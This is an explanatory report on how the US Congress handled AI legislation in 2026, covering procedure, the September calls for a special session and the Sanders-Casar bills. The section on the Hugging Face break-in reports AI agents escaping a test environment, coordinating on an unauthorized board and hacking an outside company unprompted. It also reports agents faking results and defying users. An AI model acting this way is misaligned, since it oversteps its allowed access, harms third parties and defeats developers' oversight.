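# Congress and AI: proposals for a pause, a special session and federal rules, and their prospects

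## How Congress makes law, and where AI stood before September 2026

During 2026, members of the United States Congress proposed several ways to bring the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under federal control. Some wanted a pause, a legal halt to certain kinds of AI development until safety rules existed. Others wanted binding rules on testing, or a duty on companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. In September, after a researcher's public resignation caused wider alarm, a few members asked for a special session on AI, a sitting outside Congress's planned calendar. By early December, none of these proposals had become law.

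A lack of public concern does not explain this. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

Lawmakers introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI between 2017 and May 2025, but Congress enacted fewer than 30 of them, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). None of these laws gave an agency broad authority over how companies develop or use AI. The most far-reaching, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, created a coordinating office and an advisory committee and directed support to research institutes. Others told federal agencies how to buy and use AI themselves.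 Little had changed when members returned from their summer recess on September 14, 2026. No AI bill looked close to passage, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. There was still no federal statute on how companies must test even the most powerful models or when they must stop training them.

### The path of a bill

Some of the explanation is procedural. Suppose a member of the House of Representatives writes a bill that would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes what would happen next.

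A House member files a bill electronically or drops it into the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor. The Speaker, who leads the majority party in the House, then refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it. Most subjects fall under one committee, but AI touches national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, and The Straits Times says the committees responsible "rarely move together". One proposed remedy is a select committee, which Congress creates for a single subject and whose remit spans those of several permanent committees.

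Each committee receives far more bills than it can work on, and its chair, always a member of the majority party, picks the few it will consider. The chair may hold a hearing, where witnesses discuss the bill, but to advance, the bill usually needs a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect to approve the bill, so most bills fail without a vote because the chair never schedules one.

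If the committee approves the testing bill, it goes onto a calendar, which makes it eligible for a vote but doesn't guarantee one. In the House, the majority's leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and they have two main ways to bring one up. "Suspension of the rules" allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments, and the bill needs two-thirds of those voting to pass. A special rule sets the terms for debating a single bill, which then needs only a simple majority. Special rules come from the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of the thirteen seats. A contested AI bill would realistically need a special rule, and for that it would need the cooperation of the Speaker, who since 2023 has been Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican.

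In the Senate, by contrast, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. Senators who oppose a bill can therefore filibuster it, which means preventing a final vote by keeping debate open or threatening to. To end a filibuster, at least 16 senators must sign a cloture motion, which the Senate votes on two session days later. If three-fifths of the chamber (usually 60 senators) vote for it, at most 30 more hours of consideration follow before the final vote, which requires only a simple majority. The motion to bring up the bill can usually be filibustered too, so the testing bill may need 60 votes twice.

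The Senate can take up and pass a bill more quickly by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. If a senator warns the majority leader in advance of an objection, the leader often does not ask for consent. This is called a "hold." Unanimous consent works for uncontroversial bills, but it is of little use for regulating AI if even one senator thinks regulation would give China an advantage.

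Both chambers must then pass the same text, either by sending amended versions back and forth or by appointing a conference committee to write a compromise. The president has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill into law or veto it. If the president does neither, the bill still becomes law, except in certain circumstances when Congress has adjourned. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Overrides are rare, so the president's views shape bills long before any reach the White House. Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, according to an Associated Press report that WFTV carried in November 2026.

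A bill must complete all of these steps within one two-year Congress. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not finished by then dies. A sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce the bill in the 120th Congress and start over. Outgoing members can still legislate between the November election and January 3, a period called the lame-duck session. Sponsors who are short of time often try to attach their text to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense authorization act. The Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 enacted AI measures, and nearly half of them, including the 2020 act, passed this way, as provisions of defense authorization or spending laws.

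### Frontier models, superintelligence and self-improvement

Three terms recur in the bills. The first is "frontier model", which means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Because the most capable models change every few months, a law needs a measurable threshold. Drafters have based it on different criteria, such as the computing power used in training or the developer's revenue. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, combined computing power with cost.

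Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks, but legal definitions vary and can be broader. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced on September 3, 2026 covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of tasks, according to the bill summary that MeriTalk (2026) reported. That wording would include a system that only equals human performance.

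Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design or train more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement, so that each generation speeds up the next. The fear is that capabilities would then grow faster than people could test them or write rules for them. Legislators would find it hard to define what to restrict, because AI tools already help engineers with ordinary programming.

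### What Washington tried in 2023 and 2024

Congress had already spent considerable time on AI before 2026. In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat from New York, formed a working group with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They arranged three briefings for senators that summer and nine closed meetings that fall, called AI Insight Forums, where more than 150 experts from companies, universities, unions and civil rights groups discussed topics from elections to national security. The group chose to work outside the committees because AI did not fit within any of them.

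In May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a 31-page policy roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its firmest recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI innovation, a figure it took from an earlier national commission. Its safety recommendations were much looser. It encouraged committees to look for gaps in existing law and, "if necessary", to place case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses. The senators' thinking on the most powerful systems was still at an early stage. According to the summary by Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, they noted that nobody agreed on what artificial general intelligence was, and asked committees to define it better, estimate how likely it was and build a policy on the answer.

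The roadmap was not a bill, and Schumer did not plan to turn it into one. He said that month that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan", and FedScoop quoted him as saying that committees would do the work on a bipartisan basis. This returned AI to the divided committee jurisdictions that the working group had meant to get around. Less than eight months of the 118th Congress remained, with a presidential election before it ended. Republicans controlled the House, so any law needed agreement from both parties. Bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk systems and data privacy all failed.

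People disagree about who was to blame. Schumer said Senate Republicans had walked away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run an AI policy organization and had objected to the closed forums in 2023, think the secrecy contributed because it kept the press and the public from understanding the proposals or the need to act. They may be right that open hearings would have built more pressure, but secrecy seems unlikely to have been the main cause, since the House effort described below included hearings and produced no law on frontier models either.

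The executive branch moved faster than Congress. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that gave more than 50 federal agencies over 100 tasks. It also used the Defense Production Act, an existing law, to make companies developing certain powerful models report to the government on how they trained and tested them. Owners of very large computing facilities had to report too. These duties were the closest the federal government had come to a binding rule on frontier developers, but they gave officials no power to hold a model back. Biden's administration then asked Congress to legislate, but Congress did not. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duties lapsed. A statute would have stayed in force after the change of president unless both chambers had voted to repeal it.

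In February 2024, House leaders appointed a bipartisan AI task force of 24 members, chaired by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. Its 273-page report, dated December 17, 2024, contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, describe the report's focus as the global race for leadership in AI innovation. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, hoped the report would be "instructive for enlightened legislative action moving forward" (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024).

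There was almost no time for such action because the 118th Congress ended 17 days later. The task force favored incremental steps and regulation sector by sector, with health regulators handling medical AI and financial regulators handling AI in banking, for example. Those agencies know their fields, but this approach leaves nobody in charge of a general-purpose model before it is put to a particular use, which is the stage the 2026 bills mostly address.

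From January 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House. Their leaders called AI a priority but concentrated on innovation, and the Associated Press found no major push for safeguards. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service summarized the main arguments over regulation. Opponents of broad rules said that companies were already regulating themselves, that agencies could apply existing law, and that new duties would burden small firms most and slow U.S. progress relative to foreign competitors. Supporters said clear rules would reduce legal uncertainty and increase public trust in AI. A third group considered the choice between regulation and innovation a false one and wanted rules for particular uses. Meanwhile, states passed their own AI laws, which led to a separate dispute over whether federal law should override them, known as preemption.

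### The break-in at Hugging Face

The claim that companies could regulate themselves became harder to defend in July 2026. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped an internal test of hacking skills at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, whose site developers use to store and share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had traded messages on an unauthorized board and that roughly 700 had joined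 the attack without any human telling them to, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Other companies had similar cases. By early September, MeriTalk reported, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models got into the real systems of outside organizations during tests, and Meta had acknowledged one. METR, the research institute behind the OpenAI investigation, had documented 44 incidents of agents defying users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Lawmakers cite these incidents because they can now argue from actual events instead of forecasts. Sanders's office named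 all three companies when it presented the bill of September 3. Lieu, by then a sponsor of a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down, told CNN that people "have to be able to turn off AI systems or agents that go rogue". The details also matter for drafting laws. OpenAI never meant to release the internal research model behind the Hugging Face attack, so a bill like the imaginary one above, which requires tests only before release, would not have covered it.

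## The September 2026 calls for a special session

On September 3, 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson canceled two weeks of House votes planned for late September. He had said earlier that he did not intend to cancel any that month, according to ABC News' *Speaker Johnson, in reversal, cancels House votes* (2026). The House had originally expected to sit for all of September, Monnin reported in *House GOP Leadership Cancels Two Weeks of Votes Ahead of the Midterms* (2026). Under the new schedule, members would return from their summer break on Monday, September 14, stay for four days, and then campaign for the November 3 midterm elections. They would next vote on November 9.

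The change gave members more time in their districts and had no apparent connection to AI. Five days later, a researcher's resignation set off a week of demands that the House, which was about to leave, pass AI laws.

### From Coxon's resignation to the recess

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry on Tuesday, September 8, and publicly explained why. He said neither company was acting responsibly enough in an uncontrolled race toward superintelligence that could improve itself, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*. He expected superhuman systems that could soon hack anything, transform a field overnight and acquire real power and resources. He also said that people who build these models seriously believe AI could kill humanity within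 ten years, and that executives who sound moderate in public are very frightened in private. A CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva quotes a shorter timescale, "by the end of the decade".

Nobody outside the companies could check what executives felt in private, but Coxon was clearly not alone in worrying. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, had signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That is a milder request than a halt, and a person could sign the statement without sharing the ten-year fear. Solender reported in *Scoop* (2026) that other current and former Anthropic researchers gave similar warnings after Coxon resigned.

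Members of Congress responded with a rush of proposals on September 9, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a new regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for urgent safety talks with China. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, notified OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a subcommittee Hawley oversees was investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

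Some Republicans doubted Coxon's motives. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes and warn about extinction. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Even if he had received help, that would have little bearing on whether he was right. Cruz himself told the hosts of ABC's *The View* that same Wednesday, "This is scary stuff," so he too seems to have thought the danger was real.

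On Friday, September 11, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was circulating a letter asking Johnson to bring the House back at once. Three other Democrats had signed it: George Whitesides and Ted Lieu of California, and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts.

The next day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking AI developers to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said within hours that they agreed, The Straits Times reported. The heads of three competing companies were now asking for restraint that might cost them money, which was harder for skeptical members of Congress to dismiss than earlier warnings they could have attributed to unhappy or partisan staff. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, called the executives' comments "a bright flashing red light" for Congress and the president.

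On Sunday, September 13, Johnson rejected the idea of an emergency session. He told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and that people should not panic. He wanted political leaders to meet the executives instead, and said they should "go in a big room, close the door and sort this out". Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, also favored a summit, but because he thought the ordinary committee process might take three years to put a framework in place, which would be too late.

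Both chambers returned on Monday. Chuck Schumer, now the Senate minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and AI-enabled attacks on U.S. infrastructure. His request did not commit anyone to a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, went further and said Congress should not leave until it had done something decisive. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax.

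On Tuesday Johnson gave a second reason for leaving that applied to every subject. He said House bills were piling up in the Senate, so sending more felt like "a pointless exercise" when members could be campaigning, according to RedState's *House Going Home* (2026). On Wednesday, September 16, he canceled Thursday's votes as well. "The House has done its work," he told reporters, as quoted in CBS News' *House cancels votes, cutting week short before adjourning until after midterms*. The early departure also postponed a vote on impeaching Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, though Johnson called it "ridiculous" to suggest this was the motive.

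Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged a private briefing on AI risks for senators of both parties that same Wednesday, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The speakers were to include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Any law would also need votes from the House, whose members were going home.

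### What Luna and the Democrats wanted

Luna's proposal was the broader and vaguer of the two. Press reports describe a special session devoted to AI, but mention no bill for it to pass, no condition for ending it, and no pause on self-improving AI. Her call is evidence that at least one Republican considered AI urgent enough for a special session, but not that she supported any particular restriction.

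In a letter, Liccardo and his colleagues asked the House to return immediately and "remain in session until Congress advances meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". By September 16 the letter had 107 signatures, all from Democrats, as Stan reported in *Action, not vacation* (2026). That was about half of the House Democrats and far short of a majority of the chamber. The House had by then reconvened on its normal schedule, so in practice they were asking it to cancel the coming recess and hold votes.

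The condition for going home was loose, because the signers did not specify whether a bill "advances" when a committee approves it, when one chamber passes it or when it becomes law. They named bills they wanted the House to consider, including the FRONTIER Act, a proposed national framework for advanced models from Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, and the AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, which would require developers to keep a way to slow or shut down their systems. According to the CNBC report, the signers also mentioned a waiver of antitrust law so that companies could cooperate on safety. None of these proposals was a pause on AI development, and the signers were open to other approaches.

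The dangers they described were also broader than Coxon's. They mentioned large-scale cyber breaches and the use of AI to develop biological or chemical weapons, and pointed to recent reports of misuse, according to NBC Palm Springs' *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns* (2026). That month Anthropic had reported that an Iran-linked operation used Claude to analyze public information and develop recommendations for targeting U.S. naval forces. In cases like this, a person directs the AI toward a harmful end, whereas Coxon was mainly worried about systems that nobody could direct. A shutdown requirement is aimed more at uncontrollable systems, while preventing misuse depends more on controlling who can use a model and what it will help with. Two signers of the letter could therefore both support "AI safeguards" and have quite different laws in mind.

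A separate letter gives a better idea of what Republicans would support. Ten House members, led by Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, asked Johnson and Jeffries to take up AI legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Three were Republicans: Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. The ten members wrote that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, so Congress could not rely on companies' own testing and selective reporting. They wanted legislation to advance "as soon as practicable" but did not ask Johnson to cancel the recess. That wording would let a Republican press for a law without criticizing the Speaker's calendar seven weeks before an election.

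### Who can call Congress back

Two procedures could have produced the sitting that Luna or Liccardo wanted. Under Article II, section 3 of the Constitution, the president may "on extraordinary Occasions, convene both Houses, or either of them". The president decides what counts as extraordinary and needs no request or consent from Congress. But once Congress convenes, the president cannot make members hold a hearing, consider a bill or vote for it, and the filibuster applies as usual.

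Presidents used this power fairly often when Congress spent much of the year away, but they have rarely needed it since Congress began sitting for most of the year. Harry Truman was the last to use it, in 1948. Truman, a Democrat, was widely expected to lose that year's election, and Republicans controlled both chambers. The Republican platform endorsed action on housing, civil rights and other matters that he said the Republican Congress had failed to address. In his speech accepting the Democratic nomination, he announced that he would call Congress back on July 26 and challenged Republicans to pass what they said they supported.

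Truman's 1948 special session lasted less than two weeks. Congress passed a limited anti-inflation law, which restored some controls on consumer credit, and a housing law without the public housing Truman wanted. It also approved a loan for the United Nations headquarters. Southern senators filibustered and defeated a bill against poll taxes, which states used to keep Black citizens from voting. The session produced little legislation, but it gave Truman a useful argument in his campaign against the "do-nothing" Congress. He won, and Democrats took back both chambers.

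The same procedure was of little use to Luna or the Democrats in September 2026, because they had no power to call a session themselves. Trump could have convened Congress on his own authority, but he and the Speaker were both against it. Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies, whereas the president in 1948 had wanted action that the congressional majority resisted.

Congressional leaders control the other procedure. The Constitution does not allow either chamber to adjourn for more than three days without the other's consent, so during long breaks both usually hold "pro forma" sessions, which last a few minutes and normally involve no business. Since the House is still formally meeting, the Speaker can schedule votes and tell members to return. If the two chambers agree to a longer adjournment, their resolution normally lets the leaders call members back early. To cancel a recess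 before it starts, the leaders only have to keep votes on the calendar.

Calling lawmakers back from recess has worked when the leaders already had a bill they wanted to pass. In August 2010, Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the House back from its summer break to approve $26 billion for teachers' jobs and state health programs. The Senate had passed the bill a few days earlier, so the House needed only one day, and President Barack Obama signed it that evening.

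Johnson told reporters he would bring the House back on 48 hours' notice for other bills if the Senate moved "some of these important pieces of legislation". The Senate was then working on a college sports bill and faster permits for construction projects, and Johnson had also complained that it was holding up bills on agriculture and cryptocurrency. There was no legal or practical obstacle to a recall, but Johnson had not included AI among the subjects that would justify one.

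### Could an emergency session have produced a law?

Supporters of a session argued mainly that AI was advancing too fast for Congress's usual pace. If AI systems soon help build their successors, a bill that takes years to pass could describe systems nobody uses anymore. The summer's break-ins had shown that companies could lose control of their agents during tests, and the companies' own leaders now said development was moving too fast.

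This is a good argument for starting soon, but it does not show that a few extra weeks in September would have mattered. The House was going to be away for almost eight weeks. Someone who expects disaster within four or ten years has reason to worry about that delay, but much more reason to worry about whether Congress would act when it returned. A stronger, political argument is that public alarm was high and members facing voters had a reason to show results. An industry source told CNBC that a bill with "real momentum" would probably emerge within a week, partly because candidates wanted an accomplishment on AI, but the House left instead.

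Executives who wanted AI development to slow did not necessarily want any particular law. The Hindustan Times reprint notes that companies that welcomed oversight in public had sometimes warned in private against rules they considered too burdensome. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on September 9 that the "AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company meant to use it. An emergency session would have given the companies' lobbyists, as well as the companies' critics, a chance to influence legislation.

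Johnson responded on September 15 that companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." Sacks had already told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. They were right that no law prevents one company from training its models more slowly. But companies have the least incentive to slow down when they act alone, because they may lose customers and staff to competitors. If competitors agree to slow down together, they may violate antitrust law, which is presumably why the Democrats included an antitrust waiver among their proposals.

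Johnson's more serious objection was about expertise. If he called everyone in and told them to regulate AI, he said, "nobody in the room knows yet what that should look like". He overstated this, since the House's own task force had made 89 recommendations in 2024, and its Republican chair, Obernolte, had since co-written a bill. But Johnson was right that members did not agree. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, an NPR report, describes disagreement even over whether regulating AI was Congress's job.

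Members can also use a session to reach agreement. The signers of Liccardo's letter asked for "consideration, public debate, thoughtful amendment, and action", which could have begun with hearings and a markup. Johnson argued that Congress needed more time to get the policy right, but it is hard to see how fewer working days would help. Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, called the cancellation of Thursday's votes "unacceptable" and counted at least 63 voting days that the House had canceled during this Congress.

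Haste is a real danger, and the financial crisis of 2008 is probably the best test of it. That September, less than seven weeks before an election, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banking system. Congress put off its departure. The House rejected a first version of the bill on September 29, and an amended one became law on October 3. So Congress can legislate on a highly technical subject in two weeks, but President George W. Bush and the leaders of both parties wanted that law, and the Treasury had supplied a first draft. In its haste, Congress also gave the Treasury such wide discretion that the department, which had asked for the money to buy troubled assets, was soon using much of it to buy shares in banks.

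Nothing comparable was ready for AI. Trahan said, "We have legislative proposals ready," which was true in the narrow sense that the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both had text and a sponsor from each party. But no AI safety bill had enough support to reach a floor vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Some Democrats and safety advocates opposed the FRONTIER Act because it would override some state laws. The bill was therefore unlikely to get the two-thirds vote needed to pass under suspension of the rules, and a special rule would have needed Johnson's cooperation.

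The Senate was less prepared. Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on a bill but had not published it. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican, said he did not see "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote". A bill on federal testing from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also lacked the support to advance. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, but Casar said on September 16 that their formal text was still to come, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*.

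Four days would therefore have been enough for the House to vote on the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act if Johnson had wanted a vote, but almost certainly not enough for Congress to enact a law. The Daily Beast's *MAGA House Republicans Give Themselves Epic Vacation* reported that the House took up bills on bird habitat and invasive species that week and voted 220 to 204 to end the war in Iran. House leaders had also planned a vote on protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers. The Senate expected to sit until the end of September, long enough to work through a filibuster on one contested bill, but it had no agreed text and no sign of 60 votes.

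A longer session might have changed this, but neither party's leaders had much reason to want one. Republicans were defending a narrow House majority and wanted to campaign. Democrats expected to control at least one chamber in January and, NPR reported, appeared ready to wait. Waiting would let them write a bill with their own committee chairs instead of negotiating one with Johnson's. The 107 signers may well have been sincere, but Johnson's refusal did their party little harm and gave Democratic candidates something to say about AI in October.

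## The Sanders bills to halt data centers and ban superintelligence

On September 23, 2026, a week after the House left Washington, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the formal text Casar had promised. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and halt work on a much larger group of AI systems until a new federal department writes rules for them.

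This was Sanders's second attempt that year to stop AI development by law. In March he had introduced a bill to halt construction of data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run their models. That bill would limit the computing power available to everyone, while the September bill would restrict particular models based on how much computing power went into them and what they can do.

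### Halting construction

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes further laws. A site would count as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. Whatever its use, a site would also count if it can draw more than 20 megawatts (about as much as 16,000 American homes use on average) and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. High-power racks and liquid cooling are typical of AI computing, and the largest AI sites need at least fifty times the bill's 20-megawatt minimum.

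Construction could not "commence or proceed", so work would stop on half-finished sites too. Existing data centers could keep running, and companies could still train models in them.

The bill details the laws that Congress would have to pass before the moratorium could end. The government would have to review and approve AI products for safety and effectiveness before their release. The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and ensure that the public shared in the companies' wealth. Data centers built afterwards could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

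Most of these conditions have little to do with dangerous AI. Even if Congress worked out how to test frontier models, it would still have to settle arguments about wages, energy and the distribution of wealth before construction could resume. The wide range of conditions does match what bothers many people about data centers. In a recent AP-NORC poll, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

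The list of conditions also would not bind a later Congress, which could lift the halt with a one-sentence law that met none of them. But the moratorium would change who benefits when Congress does nothing. Companies can now keep building while 41 senators filibuster an AI safety bill. Under the moratorium, construction would stay halted if 41 senators filibustered a bill to end it, so the companies would have a strong reason to want Congress to legislate.

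Enforcement looks weak by comparison. The bill sets no fine or prison term for someone who builds a data center anyway, though the Department of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The Secretary of Energy would also publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's finances, energy and water use, and emissions.

The export provisions are much tougher. The Secretary of Commerce would have to ban exports of chips, computers, and networking and storage equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The ban would also cover hardware for training or running AI at scale outside those data centers. PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction* points out that the ban would apply to China. It would presumably apply to most U.S. allies too, since it is hard to think of a country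 whose laws guarantee everything on Sanders's list.

Sanders announced the plan with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who was to introduce a House version, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. They presented the halt as a way to allow time for strong federal rules, Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Sanders introduced the Senate bill alone on March 25, and it went to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee.

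A halt to construction is an indirect safety measure. It would limit the total supply of computing power, but a company could still train a more dangerous model by moving chips from customers to research. Better training methods would also let it get more out of the same hardware. A hospital that wanted to use an existing, harmless model, however, might find no capacity available. The main advantage of a halt is that inspectors can easily check compliance, because satellites can detect a building site the size of a small town but not a training run inside an existing data center.

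### A ban, a pause and a new department

On September 3, Sanders and Casar announced that they would introduce a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), says that in 2025 Meta promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems became too advanced for them to operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar said none of the three companies had done much to act on these promises, and they wanted a law to enforce them.

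Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI* says the bill would also forbid people to own or fund it. The ban would also cover systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement.

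The pause covers "advanced" AI, which the bill defines by computing power instead of ability. The threshold is 10^25 calculations during training, and the head of the new department would adjust it every year. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Biden's 2023 reporting requirement started at ten times that amount. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The pause would therefore apply to the frontier models of 2026 and to many weaker ones.

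During the pause, companies would not be allowed to train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Models already on the market could stay there. But by this description, a company could not retrain a released model even to fix a dangerous fault, which seems odd for a safety law.

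The pause would begin at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). That could take a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later, but Senate Republicans held up confirmation of a director until July 2013. A president who disliked the new AI department could leave its posts empty, though here the delay would hurt the companies, which would probably lobby for quick appointments. A president who disliked the pause might instead fill the department quickly with people who would write lenient rules.

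After the pause, a company that wanted to build a new advanced model would first need a federal charter, a license the department could revoke. It would then have to submit a plan before starting development. During development, the department would have full access to the company's systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Officials could order the company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it inoperable. The company would also need approval before releasing the model to the public.

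The Sanders bill goes much further than requiring companies to test models before release. It would have let the department inspect even the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack while OpenAI was still training it. The bill also conflicts directly with Trump's policy. The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

The sponsors say they based the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that dissolves the company and permanently ends its business. The company could also be forced to surrender its technology to the government for destruction. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could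 individuals working outside any company. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years.

Recklessness generally means ignoring a known serious risk. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove only that an executive knew the company might be building superintelligence and went ahead, not that the executive set out to build it. Executives would need to know fairly exactly what counted as superintelligence.

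### Which systems would count as superintelligence

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they published on September 3, covered any AI system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. Their September 23 release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" and does not mention systems that someone could easily modify.

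Under both versions, an AI also counts as superintelligence if it is capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the U.S. government. The earlier summary also included "undermining" the government, which the later release leaves out.
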